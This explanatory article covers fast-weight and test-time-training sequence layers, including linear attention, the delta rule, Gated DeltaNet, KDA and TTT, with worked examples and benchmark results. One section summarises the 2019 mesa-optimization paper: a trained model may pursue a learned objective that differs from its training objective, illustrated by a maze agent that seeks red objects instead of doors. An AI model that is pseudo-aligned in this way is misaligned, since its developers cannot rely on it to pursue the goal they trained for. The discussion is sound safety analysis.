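# Sequence layers built as inner optimizers: fast weights, test-time training and mesa-optimization

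## Sequence layers, fast weights and the idea of an inner optimizer

Language models are neural networks that predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A sequence layer lets the output at one token depend on the tokens before it. The other layers process each token separately, so the network can carry information over from earlier text only through the memory of its sequence layers. In a growing family of designs, that memory is a small model or a changing state, and the layer updates it by running a step of an optimization algorithm as the text comes in. Designers build this algorithm into the layer, whereas AI safety researchers use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a network that runs an optimization algorithm it acquired through training. The two look similar, and the term is also used in the literature on these layers.

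### Keys, values and queries

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes every sequence layer by its initial memory, the rule that updates this memory at each token, and the rule that computes an output from it. In most current designs, the network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and the layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a key, a value and a query. The key is the address to write to, the value is the content to write there, and the query is the address to read from.

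Softmax attention, the standard sequence layer of the Transformer architecture, keeps the key and value of every past token. To produce an output, it scores each past token by taking the dot product of the current query with that token's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and sharpens the differences between them. The output is the weighted average of the stored values. Both the memory and the computation per token grow with the text. At the ten-thousandth token, the layer makes ten thousand comparisons, bringing the total to about fifty million. Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that practical models therefore set a maximum length in advance and drop whatever falls outside it.

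The alternative is a memory of fixed size. In its simplest form the memory is a matrix W, which starts at zero. To store a pair, the layer multiplies the value v by the key k to form a matrix and adds it:

W ← W + v kᵀ

The layer reads from W by multiplying it by the query q. Since (v kᵀ)q equals v times the dot product of k and q, each stored value is scaled by how well its key matches the query. Irie and Gershman show that the output is exactly that of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. The amount of computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

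The drawback is that a matrix can hold only a limited number of pairs before they begin to interfere with one another. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) lists this interference as a persistent weakness even of newer fixed-size designs that can selectively forget and overwrite. Sun and colleagues measured a related limit on books of up to 32,000 tokens. A Transformer's predictions kept improving with more text, while those of Mamba, a well-known layer with a fixed-size state, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

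A fixed-size memory therefore needs a good rule for deciding what to keep. Sun and colleagues based theirs on how machine learning models are trained. Training compresses an enormous body of text into a model's weights well enough that the model learns the structure of the text. They proposed treating the text so far as a small training set, the memory as a small model, and the update rule as a training step.

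### A gradient step on a single number

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is. The smallest possible memory is a single weight w, which returns wk when given a key k. If the correct value for that key is v, we can define the loss as half the squared error, ½(v − wk)². For example, when k = 2, v = 6 and w = 0, the memory returns 0, the error is 6 and the loss is 18.

The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes, here −k(v − wk), which comes to −12. A negative slope means that the loss falls as w rises. A gradient step moves w against the slope by an amount proportional to it:

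w ← w − η × gradient

The factor η is the step size, or learning rate. The results of a single step from w = 0 depend heavily on it:

| Step size η | New w | Memory's answer to the key | Remaining error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.48 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 | −3.6 | 6.48 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 12.0 | −6.0 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 14.4 | −8.4 | 35.28 |

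Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηk². With a step size of 0.1, the error shrinks steadily. At 0.4, each step overshoots the right answer, but by less than the previous error, so repeated steps still converge. At 0.5, the weight alternates between 0 and 6 indefinitely, and above 0.5 every step increases the error. The limit of 0.5 is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss, which here is k², or 4. More generally, *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, proves that for any smooth loss, a step reduces the loss if its size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, unless the slope is already zero.

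The ceiling on the step size matters for sequence layers because the curvature depends on the key, which changes with every token. A step size that suits a short key can make updates diverge on a long one. Irie and Gershman recommend rescaling keys to length one, partly for stability. For a matrix memory with the squared-error loss, this sets the ceiling at 2 for every token.

### Two nested loops

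In the example, the key, value, step size and starting weight were given. In a real layer they come from ordinary trained parameters, so the network has two kinds of weights. The slow weights are these trained parameters, including the three matrices that produce keys, values and queries. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network processes a text. The layer updates the fast weights, like w above, as it processes the text, and they serve as its memory. Irie and Gershman describe this as a slow network that programs a fast one by generating the changes to its weights.

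The changes to the fast weights make up the inner loop. In the basic version, the layer computes a key, a value and a query from each token, and in many designs a step size too. It then takes one gradient step on the inner loss, which measures how far the memory's output for the key is from the value. Finally, it applies the updated memory to the query and passes the result to the rest of the network. The fast weights return to their starting values when a new text begins. Many designs change this timing, mostly to make better use of the hardware. For example, *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cuts text into chunks of 4,096 tokens and updates the memory once per chunk. Each token therefore reads a memory updated only on earlier chunks, and a separate attention mechanism covers the nearby text.

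An inner objective is the quantity that an inner loop reduces, and it is not always this loss. In some layers it is an energy, a function that assigns a number to each state of the layer, and the inner loop lowers the energy by updating the state rather than a set of weights.

The outer loop is ordinary training. It runs the whole network on many texts, measures the error in the next-token predictions, and updates the slow weights with its own gradient steps.

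The inner loop runs during both training and use. After training, the slow weights are frozen, but the layer still takes gradient steps on its fast weights as it processes each text, and the fast weights are reset before the next one. Fine-tuning instead continues to train a finished model's ordinary parameters.

The outer loop also trains through the inner one. Suppose that after the step of size 0.1, a later token produces the query 2, so the memory returns 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Starting from w = 0, this output is η × k × v × q, which shows how it depends on the step size, the key and the value. If an output of 6 would have led to a better prediction of the next token, backpropagation (the procedure that traces an error back to the parameters behind it) adjusts the slow weights in ways that would have made those quantities larger. The write already contains a gradient, so this means taking gradients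 of gradients, which Sun and colleagues note is a well-explored technique in meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn.

If an output of 1 had been better, the same procedure would have reduced the step size, and the memory would have fitted its stored pair less well. The two loops optimize different quantities, as Cai and colleagues put it. The prediction loss trains the slow weights, while the inner loss only determines each write. In designs of this kind, the outer loop does not reward a low inner loss for its own sake. Sun and colleagues describe the outer loop as selecting, from a family of possible inner tasks, one that helps the network predict text.

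Layers with an inner loop are in use at large scale. Kimi K3, an open 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is built on a layer called Kimi Delta Attention (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). This layer uses the delta rule, the matrix form of the gradient step above, and adds a gate that lets some parts of the memory fade faster than others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Kimi K3 has 69 such layers out of 93 (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps all 69 and changes only the other 24, which use forms of attention.

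### Optimizers, mesa-optimizers and a bottle cap

In the safety literature, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* what would happen if training produced a network that was itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches for parameters with a low loss. So does a planning program that compares possible plans.

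Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no search and has no objective. The person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes an ordinary image classifier to make few errors, but the network itself generally optimizes nothing.

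The example comes from Daniel Filan's blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. The post argues against definitions that call a system an optimizer of some quantity whenever the quantity would be much lower without the system. Filan grants that a defender of such definitions could reply that a bottle cap is more simply described as a rigid object than as an optimizer. The post therefore adds a harder case, the liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Without a working liver, Filan would earn nothing and have far less in the bank, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing a bank balance. Filan concludes that a definition should depend on the internal details of the algorithm, and offers gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed) as a clear case of optimization, because one can tell that each iteration improves its objective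 a little. The post does not give a full definition, and in a later review Filan knew of no adequate one. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, so their own definition works better on clear cases than on borderline ones.

Their other terms build on this one. The base optimizer is the process that produces the model, normally gradient descent, so it is the outer loop in the vocabulary above. A mesa-optimizer is a model that the base optimizer finds and that is itself an optimizer. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to mean a level below instead of above. They caution that the term refers to the whole trained network, insofar as it carries out an optimization process, and not to a part of the network or an agent inside it.

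The base objective is the criterion by which the base optimizer chooses among possible models. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which a mesa-optimizer chooses among possible outputs. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective. (Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective agree with what the programmers intended.)

Mesa-optimization is a concern because programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good performance in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. In training all the doors are red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate competently to the wrong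 place. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned. They also worry that a system might end up running a powerful optimization procedure at all when its programmers never meant it to.

Both worries concern optimization that training discovered. A footnote in the 2019 paper mentions networks of another sort, such as TreeQN and the Universal Planning Network. TreeQN is a reinforcement-learning agent that searches a tree of possible futures as part of its computation, and the footnote calls it an optimizer "by design". The Universal Planning Network has gradient descent built into it. Sequence layers with an inner loop resemble these networks in that people chose the algorithm and the form of the loss. But training still supplies the keys and values that fill in the loss. Irie and Gershman, describing layers of exactly this kind, write that a trained model which internally optimizes an objective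 is often called mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues had reserved the word for optimizers that the base optimizer finds. This leaves open what follows when designers build in the inner optimizer.

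## Fast-weight programmers and the delta rule

Researchers proposed networks with fast-changing weights decades before the Transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces the idea to 1981, when von der Malsburg described a connection's strength as the product of a slow weight and a fast one that depends on context. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut gave each connection two weights that add together and learn at different speeds, and used this network to study retraining. But according to Schlag et al., no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent to compute quick changes to fast weights.

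In Schmidhuber's fast-weight controllers of the early 1990s, a slow network produces two vectors at each step of a sequence, and the system adds their outer product (the matrix v kᵀ from the previous section) to the weights of a fast network. Earlier outer-product memories, including Hopfield's of 1982, stored patterns that people supplied, whereas Schmidhuber's slow network learns which patterns to associate. A 1993 paper on a recurrent version discussed "internal spotlights of attention".

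The 2021 proof that linear attention is a fast-weight programmer only regroups a matrix product. If the columns of a matrix K are all the past keys and the columns of V are all the past values, attention without the softmax computes V(Kᵀq) for a query q. This equals (VKᵀ)q, and VKᵀ is the sum of outer products that the slow network builds up. The match leaves out a few details. The 1991 system also passed its matrix through an activation function and had no separate query, and practical linear Transformers usually divide the output by a normalizing sum.

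The proof let Schlag and colleagues treat linear attention as a memory updated by addition, and ask whether a different update would work better. They replaced the additive update with one modelled on the delta rule, an error-correcting learning rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960.

### Two losses and two writes

Both instructions are single gradient steps, and they differ only in the loss. Recent papers usually write S for the memory matrix called W above. Given a key k and a value v, take this as the inner loss:

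L(S) = −v·(Sk)

The loss is low when the memory's answer Sk points the same way as v and is large. Written out in entries, it is minus the sum of all the terms vᵢSᵢⱼkⱼ, so its slope with respect to Sᵢⱼ is −vᵢkⱼ. Collected into a matrix, these slopes are −v kᵀ. A gradient step of size β is therefore

S ← S + β v kᵀ

With β = 1, this is the linear attention update. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FG²-GDN* that this loss has no lower bound, so the memory can grow indefinitely while the loss keeps falling. The gradient also doesn't depend on S, so the layer writes the same thing whatever the memory already holds, and a pair that arrives twice is stored at double strength.

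The other loss is half the squared error, as in the single-number example:

L(S) = ½|v − Sk|²

Its gradient is −(v − Sk)kᵀ, and the step becomes

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, and a layer that uses it is now usually called a DeltaNet. The layer reads what the memory returns for the key, compares it with the value v, and writes only the difference, which is zero if the memory already returns v.

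Multiplying the new memory by k shows how much of the error one write removes. The new error is v − Sk − β(v − Sk)(k·k), and for a key of length one, k·k is 1. So

new error = (1 − β) × old error

A β of 1 replaces the old value with the new one, 0.5 moves it halfway there, and 0 leaves it unchanged. DeltaNet computes β from the token with a learned projection and limits it to the range from 0 to 1, so a write can never overshoot the new value. Training in the outer loop effectively sets how much each token overwrites the memory.

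### What a delta write does to other keys

The guarantee covers only the current key. The write adds a multiple of kᵀ, so it changes the output for any key that overlaps with k and leaves the output for orthogonal keys unchanged.

In a small example, the memory stores single numbers, so S is a row of two entries. It starts at (0, 0), and β is 1. The first token has key k₁ = (1, 0) and value 1, and the second has key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and value 0. Both keys have unit length, and their dot product is 0.6.

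After the first token, both memories hold (1, 0). The additive memory then adds 0 times k₂, which changes nothing, so it returns 0.6 for k₂ instead of 0. The delta rule reads 0.6 for k₂, computes an error of −0.6, and adds −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the memory.

| Write rule | Final memory | Answer to k₁ (correct: 1) | Answer to k₂ (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |

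The delta rule has fixed the new pair but damaged the old one. Its total squared error over both pairs is still smaller, 0.13 against 0.36, but a memory of (1, −0.75) would return both values correctly. The Mesa layer computes this kind of solution directly. The delta rule's inner loss at each token contains only that token's pair, so the step does nothing to preserve earlier pairs. If the text repeated the two pairs in turn, the delta rule would gradually approach the correct memory, with k₁ returning 0.87 after a second round, but such repetition generally isn't guaranteed.

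### Capacity and the 2021 experiments

The additive memory retrieves the correct value for every key only if all the keys are orthogonal to one another. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d such keys, so Schlag and colleagues predicted that linear attention would start to fail once a sequence held more than d key-value pairs.

They tested this with random key-value pairs and a question about one of them at the end. The keys had 64 dimensions, and the number of pairs rose from 20 to 600 in steps of 20. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Versions that used a fixed function to expand the keys to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions each began to fail as the number of pairs approached that version's limit. Softmax attention did better than all of them, though it also had trouble converging fully beyond 500 keys.

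A second test used only 20 keys but drew 40 pairs with replacement, so a key could receive a new value several times. The correct answer was always the latest value. The additive memory failed even though it had enough capacity, because it can't remove an old value. The delta rule learned the task and beat every other update rule in the comparison.

They then trained language models on WikiText-103, which contains 103 million words of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each word, so lower is better. With 40 million parameters, the Transformer reached 34.1, linear attention 38.3 and the delta rule 35.5. With 90 million, they reached 29.6, 33.0 and 31.5. The delta rule closed two-thirds of the gap between linear attention and the Transformer in the smaller model and a little under half in the larger one, while training speed fell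 from 66,000 to 63,000 words per second.

The difference was far greater when the memory carried over from one segment of text to the next. The comparison model was Transformer-XL, a Transformer that keeps a limited window of its earlier states.

| Model (about 90 million parameters) | Numbers held in memory | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, additive | 0.13 million | over 260 |
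| Delta rule | 0.13 million | 29.4 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.13 million | 65.5 |
| Transformer-XL | 1.05 million | 30.1 |
| Transformer-XL | 6.29 million | 25.5 |

The delta rule kept working with endless input, where the additive memory broke down. It also matched a Transformer-XL with eight times the memory, though one with 48 times the memory was clearly better. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments are interesting mainly because they isolate the write rule from the rest of the network.

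The delta rule does not raise the memory's maximum capacity, since the matrix has as many entries as before. Trained networks may learn to use much less than that maximum. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, confirmed earlier findings that the memories of trained models concentrate in a few directions, and proved that a memory can't span more directions than the keys and values written to it. They could often delete about half of a trained model's key dimensions with only a modest loss in language modelling. But models made only of linear-attention layers did poorly at recalling details from far back in a long text, with or without the deletions.

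### Forgetting

A DeltaNet can remove an old association only by writing over it with a similar key. When a text changes subject, the leftovers of the previous subject stay in memory and leak into later answers. Gated DeltaNet therefore shrinks the whole memory before each write:

S ← αS, then S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The forget gate α is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from each token. If α is 0.999 at every token, an association that no later write changes fades to half its strength in about 700 tokens. An α near 0 erases almost all of the memory.

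The comparison in *Linear Attention Architectures* notes that the gate α fades useful and useless content alike, whereas the delta rule edits one direction of the memory at a time. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) uses a separate α for each dimension of the key, and so for each column of S. In the two-number example, it could keep the first entry of (0.64, −0.48) nearly intact and halve the second. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) also splits β into separate gates for erasing the old value and writing the new one.

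The gates complicate the picture of a layer that minimizes its inner loss. Shrinking the weights, known as weight decay, is a common addition to gradient descent, but it isn't a step down the squared error. Suppose the memory already returns exactly v for the current key. A plain delta write would change nothing. With a forget gate, the output first drops to αv, and the write then closes only a fraction β of the gap, so the loss on this key-value pair ends up higher than before. This can still help the network, since the outer loop trains it only on its predictions.

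### Computing the writes in parallel

For several years, the delta rule was slow to train on graphics processors, which are fast when they can do many multiplications at once. Additive writes can be computed in parallel because none depends on another. But a delta write depends on what the memory returns, which depends on every earlier write, so a direct implementation has to process the training text one token at a time.

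*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) removed most of this bottleneck. The method cuts the text into chunks and works out all the writes of a chunk together. Let S₀ be the memory at the start of the chunk and uᵢ the correction that token i writes, which is β times its error. The memory just before token i is then S₀ plus the sum of all earlier uⱼkⱼᵀ. Putting this into the delta rule gives

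uᵢ = βᵢ(vᵢ − S₀kᵢ − Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (kⱼ·kᵢ)uⱼ)

Eliminating the intermediate memories leaves a set of linear equations for the corrections. These equations link the tokens only through the dot products of their keys, which a single matrix multiplication computes. In the two-pair example, u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 0 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.6, the same correction as before. Once the processor has solved the equations, it adds all the corrections to S₀ and passes the result to the next chunk, and only this transfer remains sequential.

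The result is the same as processing tokens one at a time, apart from rounding, unlike the result of the once-per-chunk updates described earlier. The method works because the correction is a linear function of the memory. Sun, Hu and colleagues preserve this property in their own refinement, but multi-layer memories lack it. Gated DeltaNet and KDA use extended versions of the same algorithm, which made it feasible to train them at the scale of commercial models.

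### Use in current models

Delta-rule layers now make up most of the sequence layers in several widely used model families. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of standard attention. According to *dQwen3.5* (2026), the versions with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters each have 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers, and those with 4 and 9 billion each have 24 and 8. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen team, 2026) reports the same ratio for the newer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters.

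Models other than Moonshot's Kimi also use KDA. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI among those that use it, and Raschka identifies it in Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), released in November, also combines KDA with full attention in a three-to-one ratio.

The main reason for using these layers is that they save memory. The SGLang project, which develops software for running language models, gives figures for Kimi K3 spread over eight processors. The 69 KDA layers together take about 54 megabytes per processor for each request, however long the text. The 24 full-attention layers take about 27 kilobytes per token, or 27 gigabytes at a million tokens. If all 93 layers used full attention, they would take about 105 gigabytes at that length.

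None of these models relies on delta-rule layers alone. Each KDA layer in Kimi K3 has 96 heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism with separate keys and memories. Each head's memory is a 128-by-128 matrix, so it has room for at most 128 keys at right angles to one another, while the model accepts a million tokens. The Qwen team use full attention in one layer out of four because a fixed-size memory can't retrieve individual tokens exactly. Nazari and Rusch found that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 kept its long-range retrieval after they shrank its fixed-size memories, and they suggest that its attention layers may be the reason.

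The best recent evidence on whether this mixture reduces quality comes from the Qwen team. They trained three models on 480 billion tokens, each with 25 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. One model used full attention in all 28 layers. The other two used it only in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one of these used Gated DeltaNet and the other used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128 tokens.

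| Benchmark (score in %) | Full attention | Sliding-window mixture | Gated DeltaNet mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
| EvalPlus (code) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The Gated DeltaNet mixture beat full attention on eight of the nine benchmarks, so at this scale the more efficient design also performed better. The Gated DeltaNet and sliding-window mixtures contain the same number of full-attention layers, so some of Gated DeltaNet's advantage over the sliding window must come from the other layers. But Gated DeltaNet differs from a sliding window in several ways, and the Qwen team caution that the results don't show which component causes each improvement. They did not include a mixture with purely additive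 memory, which would have tested the effect of the delta rule.

Evidence on the finer gates of KDA is less consistent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA lowered the prediction loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. Sun, Hu and colleagues found little difference between the two at smaller sizes. On seven commonsense benchmarks, KDA averaged 43.1% against 43.5% for Gated DeltaNet with 340 million parameters, and 53.2% against 52.8% with 1.3 billion. On a retrieval test, the 1.3-billion-parameter models tied at 4,000 tokens, and KDA led by 55.0% to 51.0% at 8,000. Sun, Hu and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

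### Changing the step size

Much current research on these layers concerns the step size. Some of it helps the inner loop reduce its loss more effectively, while other work deliberately allows steps that don't reduce the loss.

Online Scaled DeltaNet (OSDN), by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSDN*, belongs to the former kind. DeltaNet applies one β to every dimension of the key, even though some dimensions may be active at almost every token and others rarely. Optimizers for ordinary training usually correct for such differences by giving each parameter its own step size, a technique called diagonal preconditioning. OSDN does the same with a list d of multipliers, one per key dimension:

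S ← S + β(v − Sk)(d ⊙ k)ᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of k by the matching entry of d. A write now multiplies the error by 1 − βΣdᵢkᵢ² instead of 1 − β. After each token, OSDN takes a small gradient step on d in the direction that would have brought this factor closer to zero. The multipliers of the active dimensions rise if the write left some of the error in place and fall if it overshot. The layer thus contains an optimizer that adjusts another optimizer as it processes the text. The adjustment depends only on the keys and β, not on the memory, so OSDN can compute all the multipliers in advance and then run the chunked algorithm almost unchanged.

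With 340 million parameters, OSDN improved on DeltaNet by 32% in a test of recalling facts from the text. Zhou and colleagues also measured the fraction of the error that remains after a write. The typical fraction fell from 0.54 to 0.43 at this size, and from 0.43 to 0.27 with 1.3 billion parameters. Despite this much better fit to the inner loss, the larger OSDN only equalled DeltaNet in perplexity, commonsense questions and a set of long-text tasks.

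Sun, Hu and colleagues also give each key dimension its own step size, but their model learns during ordinary training how to compute it from the token. With 1.3 billion parameters, the model averaged 54.0% on the commonsense benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for KDA.

Work on larger step sizes departs further from the idea of descent. Siems and colleagues build on an earlier proposal to let β go up to 2. At β = 2, a write flips the sign of the error without shrinking it, which doesn't help fit the pair but can be used to count. Suppose the memory holds the number 1 under some key, and every 1 in a string of bits triggers a write of the value 0 to that key with β = 2. Each write flips the sign of the stored number, so the sign shows whether the string so far contains an even or odd number of 1s. With β between 0 and 1, a write of 0 can shrink the number but can't flip its sign.

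Siems and colleagues combined this range with forget gates that can also be negative, so a single write can rotate the memory's contents. Of the KDA settings they tested, this combination was best at tracking shuffled objects over sequences longer than those in training. In language modelling, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it performed about as well as ordinary KDA.

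## Test-time training layers

A matrix memory's output is linear in the key, so doubling the key doubles the output. In 2024 Sun and colleagues proposed that the memory could be any model trainable by gradient descent, including a neural network. They called the result a test-time training (TTT) layer, because the inner loop also trains the memory while the full model is in use.

### The design of a TTT layer

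Let f be the small model, W its weights (the fast weights) and x the vector of the current token. The matrices θK, θV and θQ turn x into its key, value and query. For each token, the layer first takes one gradient step on W, with step size η, to reduce the inner loss |f(θK x; W) − θV x|². It then uses the updated W to compute its output, f(θQ x; W).

This loss adapts a standard way to train models on unlabelled data, in which the model reconstructs an input from a corrupted copy. Here the projection θK corrupts the token by keeping only some of its information. Sun and colleagues also projected the target, because not everything in a token may be worth remembering. The outer loop learns all three projections, whereas in earlier work on test-time training people designed the reconstruction task.

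The outer loop also learns the initial W, which is the same for every text, and a vector θlr that sets the step size for each token. The step size for token x is η = η₀ σ(θlr · x), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The designers choose the maximum step size η₀, the architecture of f and the squared-error form of the loss.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the inner loop reduces this loss in a trained model with 125 million parameters. On average, one step lowered the loss on the current token. The loss on new tokens also fell as the model processed more of a text, though it never reached zero.

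TTT-Linear uses a square matrix as its memory, while TTT-MLP uses a two-layer neural network whose first layer is four times as wide as the input. For stability, both normalize the memory's output and add the input to it.

### When TTT-Linear is an older layer

TTT-Linear becomes DeltaNet if it updates after every token, starts from W = 0, and leaves out the normalization and the added input. Its update is then the delta rule with β = 2η, where the factor of 2 appears because this loss lacks the ½ used earlier.

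The same simplifications give linear attention if η is ½ and every gradient is computed at the initial memory instead of the current one. That memory is empty and returns zero for every key, so the error is always the whole value v, and each token adds v kᵀ to the current memory. The two older layers therefore differ only in the weights at which they evaluate the gradient.

Sun and colleagues started from the linear-attention version and added their changes one at a time, using models with 125 million parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens:

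| Version (each row adds one change) | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, written as a TTT layer | 15.23 |
| Learned initial memory | 15.27 |
| Normalization and added input | 14.05 |
| Gradients at a memory refreshed every 16 tokens | 12.35 |
| Learned step size | 11.99 |
| Surrounding architecture taken from Mamba | 11.09 |

Refreshing the memory at which the layer computes its gradients helped most. The learned initial memory did slightly worse by itself, but the later versions did not train stably without it.

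Sun and colleagues also gave a broader definition, in which any learning method that can train on examples and make predictions yields a TTT layer. One such method stores every example and predicts a weighted average of the stored labels. With suitable weights, this is exactly softmax attention. This method takes no gradient steps, so a TTT layer in this broad sense need not contain an optimizer.

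### What mini-batches trade away

The delta rule's chunked algorithm doesn't work for a memory with two layers, because the corrections are no longer linear in the memory's weights. In the smallest case, f(k) = abk, the second layer has one weight a and the first has one weight b. With half the squared error as the loss, the correction to a is η(v − abk)bk, which contains the product ab². The corrections therefore can't be found by solving linear equations, and the layer has to compute each step before it can start the next.

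Sun and colleagues avoided this by dividing the text into mini-batches of 16 tokens and computing all 16 gradients at the weights from the start of the mini-batch. The gradients no longer depend on one another, so a processor can compute them in parallel. However, each token's gradient doesn't take into account the corrections from earlier tokens in its mini-batch.

Suppose the weights a and b both start at 1, the step size is 0.1, and the same pair, key 1 and value 2, arrives 16 times. Exact updates bring the memory's output from 1 to almost exactly 2. In a mini-batch of 16, every gradient is computed from the original error of 1, so both weights rise to 2.6 and the output overshoots to 6.76. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them prevents the overshoot, but the output then reaches only 1.21.

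In the experiments, smaller mini-batches gave better predictions and larger ones ran faster, up to a point. Sun and colleagues chose a size of 16 as a compromise. They also rearranged the computation to avoid storing individual gradients, which made training more than five times faster without changing the output.

### The experiments of 2024 and 2025

Sun and colleagues trained the first TTT models, which had 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear, Mamba and a Transformer performed about equally well for the same amount of computation. Both TTT versions were clearly better than Mamba at 8,000 tokens, and also at 32,000 tokens on books. Their predictions, like the Transformer's, kept improving throughout the longest contexts.

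It was less clear that the neural-network memory, used in TTT-MLP, was worth the extra computation. TTT-MLP predicted better than TTT-Linear at every model size but used more computation. With the same amount of computation, it was worse on short contexts and better on long ones. It also ran much more slowly than expected from its number of operations, because the processor spent its time moving the memory's weights. Sun and colleagues left open whether any version would justify the extra computation and running time.

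In *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025) applied TTT to a longer context by adding TTT-MLP layers to CogVideo-X, a 5-billion-parameter video model that made three-second clips. They fine-tuned it on about seven hours of *Tom and Jerry* cartoons. Attention covered only three seconds at a time, so the TTT layers had to carry information about the story across a minute of video, or more than 300,000 tokens.

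Human raters compared 100 videos from each method without knowing which method had made them. TTT-MLP scored 1,033 Elo points on average, sliding-window attention 999 and Gated DeltaNet 991. TTT-MLP's 34-point lead over sliding-window attention corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. In an earlier round with 18-second videos, Gated DeltaNet led TTT-MLP by 28 points. This fits the pattern in text, where the larger memory helps only when there is a lot to remember. TTT-MLP was 1.4 times slower than Gated DeltaNet at generating videos and 2.1 times slower to train.

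### Large chunks

In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) traced the slowness of TTT layers to their small mini-batches. With mini-batches of 16 tokens, a processor performs at most 16 operations per byte it fetches, but Nvidia's H100 can perform about 290 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. Many TTT layers therefore used less than 5% of the hardware's computing capacity. Their design, Large Chunk Test-Time Training (LaCT), updates the memory once per chunk of 2,000 to a million tokens and uses up to 70%.

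This efficiency allows a much larger memory. In LaCT's largest version, the fast weights amount to 40% of the model's parameters, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier designs. The memory is a neural network with three weight matrices, and its inner loss is −f(k)·v, the unbounded loss behind linear attention. To keep the weights from growing, LaCT rescales them to a fixed length after every update. The best version also passes the gradient through Muon, an optimizer that gives all directions of a gradient matrix roughly equal strength, so the size of the gradient no longer determines how far the memory moves. Later experiments on LaCT reversed the sign of the inner gradient.

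For language, LaCT reads from its memory before writing each chunk to it, and uses sliding-window attention for nearby text. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 760 million and 3 billion parameters on 32,000-token texts. LaCT predicted the later parts of these texts better than DeltaNet with the same attention window, and it was better at retrieval. At 3 billion parameters, LaCT's memory was 18 times as big as DeltaNet's, but training was only about 16% slower.

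A controlled comparison suggests that LaCT made these gains despite its large chunks. LaCT did worse on text than gated linear attention, an additive layer with forget gates, when both had linear memories of the same size. It did better only with a larger, nonlinear memory and Muon.

Images suit large chunks better because the order of their tokens matters less. In view synthesis, a model receives photographs of a scene and renders it from new camera positions. LaCT processed 48 photographs in 1.4 seconds, while full attention took 16.1 seconds for similar quality. *tttLRM* (2026) uses LaCT's design for 3D reconstruction, and *Recurrent Point Transformer via Test-Time Training* (2026) carries LaCT's fast weights forward as a memory of the scene.

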